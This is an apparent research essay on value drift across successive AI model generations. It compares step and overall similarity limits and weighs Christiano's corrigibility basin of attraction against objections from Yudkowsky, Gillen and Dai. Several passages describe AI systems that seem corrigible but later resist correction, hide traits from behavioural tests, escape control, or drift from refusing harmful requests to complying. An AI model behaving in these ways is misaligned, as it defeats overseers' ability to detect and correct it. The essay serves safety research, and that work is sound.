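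A developer doesn't have to choose between these views when assessing values, because they can compare each copy with the original separately. If both copies are within D of the original, they are at most 2D apart. Under the continuity criterion alone, they could be up to 2 × n × e apart.

### A chain that leaves and returns

Suppose a chain climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 in 20 steps and then comes back in another 20. It passes both tests at the end, but for much of that time the system acted on different values. It may have given harmful advice that nobody can undo, or written training data that will affect other models. To detect such a detour, the developer has to compare every generation with the original:

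d(V(t), V(0)) ≤ D for every t from 1 to n

If a pull towards 0.5 brought the chain back, it will probably stay near there, but if a random walk happened to cross its starting point, it will typically be 0.09 away again after another 20 steps. The score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the tests for a pull described earlier, such as starting several chains on both sides of 0.5.

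### A trait that remains inside the model

Both criteria depend on what d measures. In the number-sequence chains of Vo and colleagues, the last models no longer showed a preference for owls when they answered without a system prompt, but the preference remained in their internal activations. The models had therefore returned to the original if d is computed from those answers, but not if it is computed from the activations.

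A difference in the model's activations matters if the trait could reappear in a situation the developer cares about. The developer can estimate this risk by testing the model under many different instructions to see whether the trait returns. If it never does, the difference may be harmless, but no set of tests can cover every situation. It is safer to require similarity in both behaviour and activations, and to investigate when the two disagree.

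A new system prompt may also change a model's answers sharply without changing its weights, and deleting the prompt restores the old behaviour. The chain then fails the continuity test if the test measures those answers, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

### A change the system would endorse

Some changes are improvements. Parfit imagines hypnosis that removes five unwanted features, including laziness, a fear of flying and a nicotine addiction. The patient loses many psychological connections and is glad to lose them. Parfit suggests that the value of such a change depends on both the degree of connectedness and how good or bad the resulting features are.

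*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI systems. When a system changes its own character, the change counts as free if it comes from within and fits the system's core values, reasoning abilities and higher-order goals. More superficial traits can change much more. This would let a system learn without treating every revision as corruption, but someone must still decide which values are core.

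It also matters when the system approves of the change. In another of Parfit's examples, a young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his socialist ideals may fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it, and in middle age he does ask. The older man endorses a change that his younger self had rejected in advance, so asking only the current person would always favour the values that person ended up with.

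Approval at each step doesn't prevent cumulative drift, because approval can drift along with the values. Suppose every generation of a model approves of any score within 0.02 of its own. The score could then drift from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.02 or less, with each generation approving the next step, even though the original model would have rejected 0.9.

A developer can keep the original model and use it to evaluate the latest one, an option the Russian's wife didn't have. The evaluation isn't decisive, because the original model may reject a real improvement for lack of later evidence, or accept a harmful change because of a clever argument. If the original model's values were cruel, its approval would be a reason for concern.

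Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, allow for endorsed change. They don't want Claude's ethics to be limited by Anthropic's own mistakes, especially as Claude matures. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026) objects that Claude and people may agree about today's world and still disagree about what Claude would choose after a powerful search for improvements. The post proposes that Claude should argue its case but defer if it fails to persuade. It also acknowledges that human preferences may be no more reliable under such a search.

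### The case for each criterion and for using both

The best argument for the continuity criterion is that it allows learning. People don't expect adults to keep the values they had at ten, and a system that had to stay close to its first version would keep that version's mistakes. Small steps also give people time to notice a problem while it is small, and limit the harm any one update can do. A sudden jump may be a sign of tampering or a training error even if the new values are still within D of the old ones.

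The overall-similarity criterion measures what people usually mean by keeping the same values. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as a chain grows, and it can be applied even if nobody recorded the intermediate versions. But it doesn't distinguish an improvement from a corruption of the same size, and the choice of D is partly arbitrary.

Parfit raises a related difficulty by imagining a range of operations. In each one, surgeons replace slightly more of a person's cells, so the result is slightly less like that person and slightly more like Greta Garbo. It is hard to believe that one extra cell could decide whether the person survives. Parfit concludes that in the middle of the range, someone who knows how far each connection to the original person holds knows everything there is to know about whether that person survives. This suggests that a developer should report how far a model's values have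 moved, as well as a verdict on whether they are still the same. An exact limit can still be useful as a trigger for action, just as a speed limit is useful although nothing special happens at that speed.

Using both a step limit and an overall limit catches sudden and gradual changes. With the step limit e at 0.02 and the overall limit D at 0.1, none of the four chains in the table exceeds the step limit. But if the developer compares every generation with the original, the directed drift and attraction chains both exceed the overall limit at the sixth step. A single jump of 0.09 would stay within the overall limit but exceed the step limit.

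When a chain reaches the overall limit, people can decide whether the change was an improvement. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) proposes that a system should notice changes in its own position and justify them with new evidence. If the developer accepts the change, they could set a new reference point but permanently keep the original as a second one. Without the original, a series of changes that each seemed reasonable could lead as far as unchecked drift.

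### Christiano's basin of attraction

All these checks depend on someone outside the chain noticing a change and reversing it. Pope points out that developers mostly train models to satisfy people in single interactions, and may never train them to recover from drift. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, argues that some AI systems would recover anyway, because their own goals would lead them to. In Christiano's broad sense, an AI is corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct any mistakes they made, stay informed and stay in control.

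The argument has four premises:

1. An AI that acts on its overseer's current preferences will be corrigible if the overseer wants it to be. It switches off on request because the overseer prefers that, so it doesn't need a special mechanism.
2. Such an AI doesn't need a precise understanding of human values. Even a rough one is enough to predict that people want the off switch to work and don't want to be deceived.
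3. When it helps to build a successor, it aims for the overseer's preferences and not for its own imperfect version of them. It knows that the overseer would want a more accurate version.
4. Errors therefore tend to shrink from one generation to the next, unless one is large enough to destroy corrigibility itself.

If these premises hold, a range of similar starting values leads towards acceptable outcomes, so developers don't have to get human values exactly right. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam.

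The third premise distinguishes corrigible systems from most agents, which would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so a distortion would persist or grow. In the drift equation, s is at least 1 for those agents and below 1 for a corrigible system, whose resting point is the overseer's preferences. The argument doesn't cover an AI that defers only because deferring serves its long-term goals, since even a slight disagreement about those goals would give it a reason to resist correction.

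Whether a chain stays in the basin depends on how its rate of correction compares with its rate of new errors. Suppose each generation adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, and corrigibility breaks down if the total error exceeds 0.15. If each generation corrects 10% of the existing error, the total levels off at 0.1 and the chain stays in the basin. If each corrects only 5%, the total rises toward 0.2, and the chain leaves the basin when it passes 0.15 in the 28th generation, even though no generation added more than 0.01.

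Christiano calls the argument informal and acknowledges that some small changes to a mind would destroy corrigibility. Developers would have to design their systems to make such changes unlikely. He also warns that corrigibility learned through training may fail in unfamiliar situations, so it can't be the only protection against such failures.

### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, worries that an AI could seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave very differently when it is more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a rule it might examine and reject. He also expects a smarter AI to predict its overseer better. This supports the second premise, but an AI that can predict what someone wants won't necessarily be motivated to provide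 it.

*The limits of corrigibility* challenges the second premise. It argues that, outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out human values, especially when an AI makes powerful decisions with long-term effects. An off switch is easy to understand, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI that advises a government is informing people or steering them. Carlsmith offers a partial answer in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* For an AI that follows instructions safely, the most important motivation is to refuse certain kinds of action, such as escaping control. Carlsmith argues that this tolerates more error than pursuing exactly the right long-term outcomes.

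Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, accepts that developers can fix the problems they see, but expects this process to stop working before it reaches the most important ones. Gillen compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They will soon fix every leak, but the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To prepare it for that storm, they need to understand how the ocean differs from the lake, which they can't learn from more lake tests.

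After an AI has done a lot of research, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals, it might discover that it follows some habit only because it had never examined it. Training can make this harder to foresee, because adding examples of a visible fault to the training data may remove the behaviour without removing its cause. Gillen doubts that the AI's own help would be enough to foresee such changes, since beforehand it can only speculate about its future self, much as the researchers do.

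In the comments on the post, one commenter suggested a middle ground, in which the AI encounters problems gradually and reports each one while it still wants to help. Gillen agreed that this could sometimes happen, but expected most such realizations to be fast once the AI turns its attention to them. The commenter replied that people often stop endorsing a habit long before they manage to change it, and that people who lose their religion usually do so in stages. Gillen agreed that the religious comparison was decent and that people can sometimes catch such a process in time.

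Much of the disagreement is about how many different motivations a model could have and still pass every test that developers can run. Gillen believes there are many, and concludes that corrigibility almost certainly won't survive. Gillen reached that estimate by imagining possible flaws in future systems, and admits that this method could exaggerate the risk. The hidden owl preference supports part of the objection, because it shows that a trait can persist without a behavioural test finding it. It doesn't show that hidden traits are common in systems that appear corrigible, or that they would take over later.

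Dai (2022) argues in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* that even if an AI deferred perfectly to its overseer, the overseer's values might be distorted, for example by a current ideology or an unwillingness to hear opposing arguments. The overseer and the AI would then form a system with mistaken values. That system could improve only if there were a second basin of attraction, around the values people ought to have or would accept after careful thought. Such a basin would also help AI systems that learn human values directly, so corrigibility would lose much of its special advantage.

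One reply to Dai is that the basin may be narrow in some directions and broad in others. An AI that learned how people reason about values, not just their current conclusions, could find and correct mistakes in its reasoning. Dai responds that almost nobody works on how to do this, and that without such work, success would be a matter of luck. Another reply is that a corrigible AI at least avoids making today's values permanent. Dai doubts this too, because overseers who don't want to hear objections could use an obedient AI to avoid them.

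A further comment on Dai's post raises the question of whether a series of steps, each of which seems reasonable to the people of the time, could lead to several different stable futures, some of them terrible by today's standards. The AI would influence the society that raises the next overseers, who would then correct the AI according to their new values. Suppose the overseers' values move by 0.01 per generation in one direction, and the AI closes 10% of its gap to them each time. The AI will stay within about 0.1 of its overseers, but after 50 generations they will have moved 0.5 from where they began, and the AI will have moved about 0.4.

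### What the experiments can test

The experiments show that some chains have attractors. Texts about sweeteners converged on a similar level of certainty, copies of Claude Opus 4 tended towards spiritual themes, and models trained on senators' tweets seemed to approach a moderately left-wing lean. Nobody had chosen these end states or shown that they were good. In iterated learning, a chain's end state reflects what its learners already favour, which can be a prejudice or a virtue.

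The same pull can gradually replace a value that a developer chose carefully. If the pull is strong, the new value is also harder to correct, because later rounds of retraining or rewriting will undo part of every correction.

The self-distillation results count against any general claim that acceptable values tend to stay acceptable, because some of those models went from refusing most harmful requests to complying with almost all of them. They are much weaker evidence against Christiano, whose argument is about systems that try to correct themselves. Nobody had given those models the task of checking their successors, and the same is true of the chains that restarted from an initial model and lost an installed trait. The developer's choice to restart pulled those chains back toward the initial model, and it would have done so equally well if that model had been bad.

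A more direct test would start with copies of a model that differ in how willing they are to accept correction. Each copy would examine its successor and choose the successor's training data, and researchers would measure willingness with the same external test in every generation. If there is a basin of attraction, copies that start above some threshold should become more willing over the generations, while those that start below it should become less willing. A lower threshold would mean a broader basin.

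To address Gillen's objection, researchers would have to repeat the measurements in conditions very different from those they designed the loop in, such as after giving the models much more freedom to change themselves. Dai's objection is harder to test, because the researchers' own values determine what counts as a successful correction.
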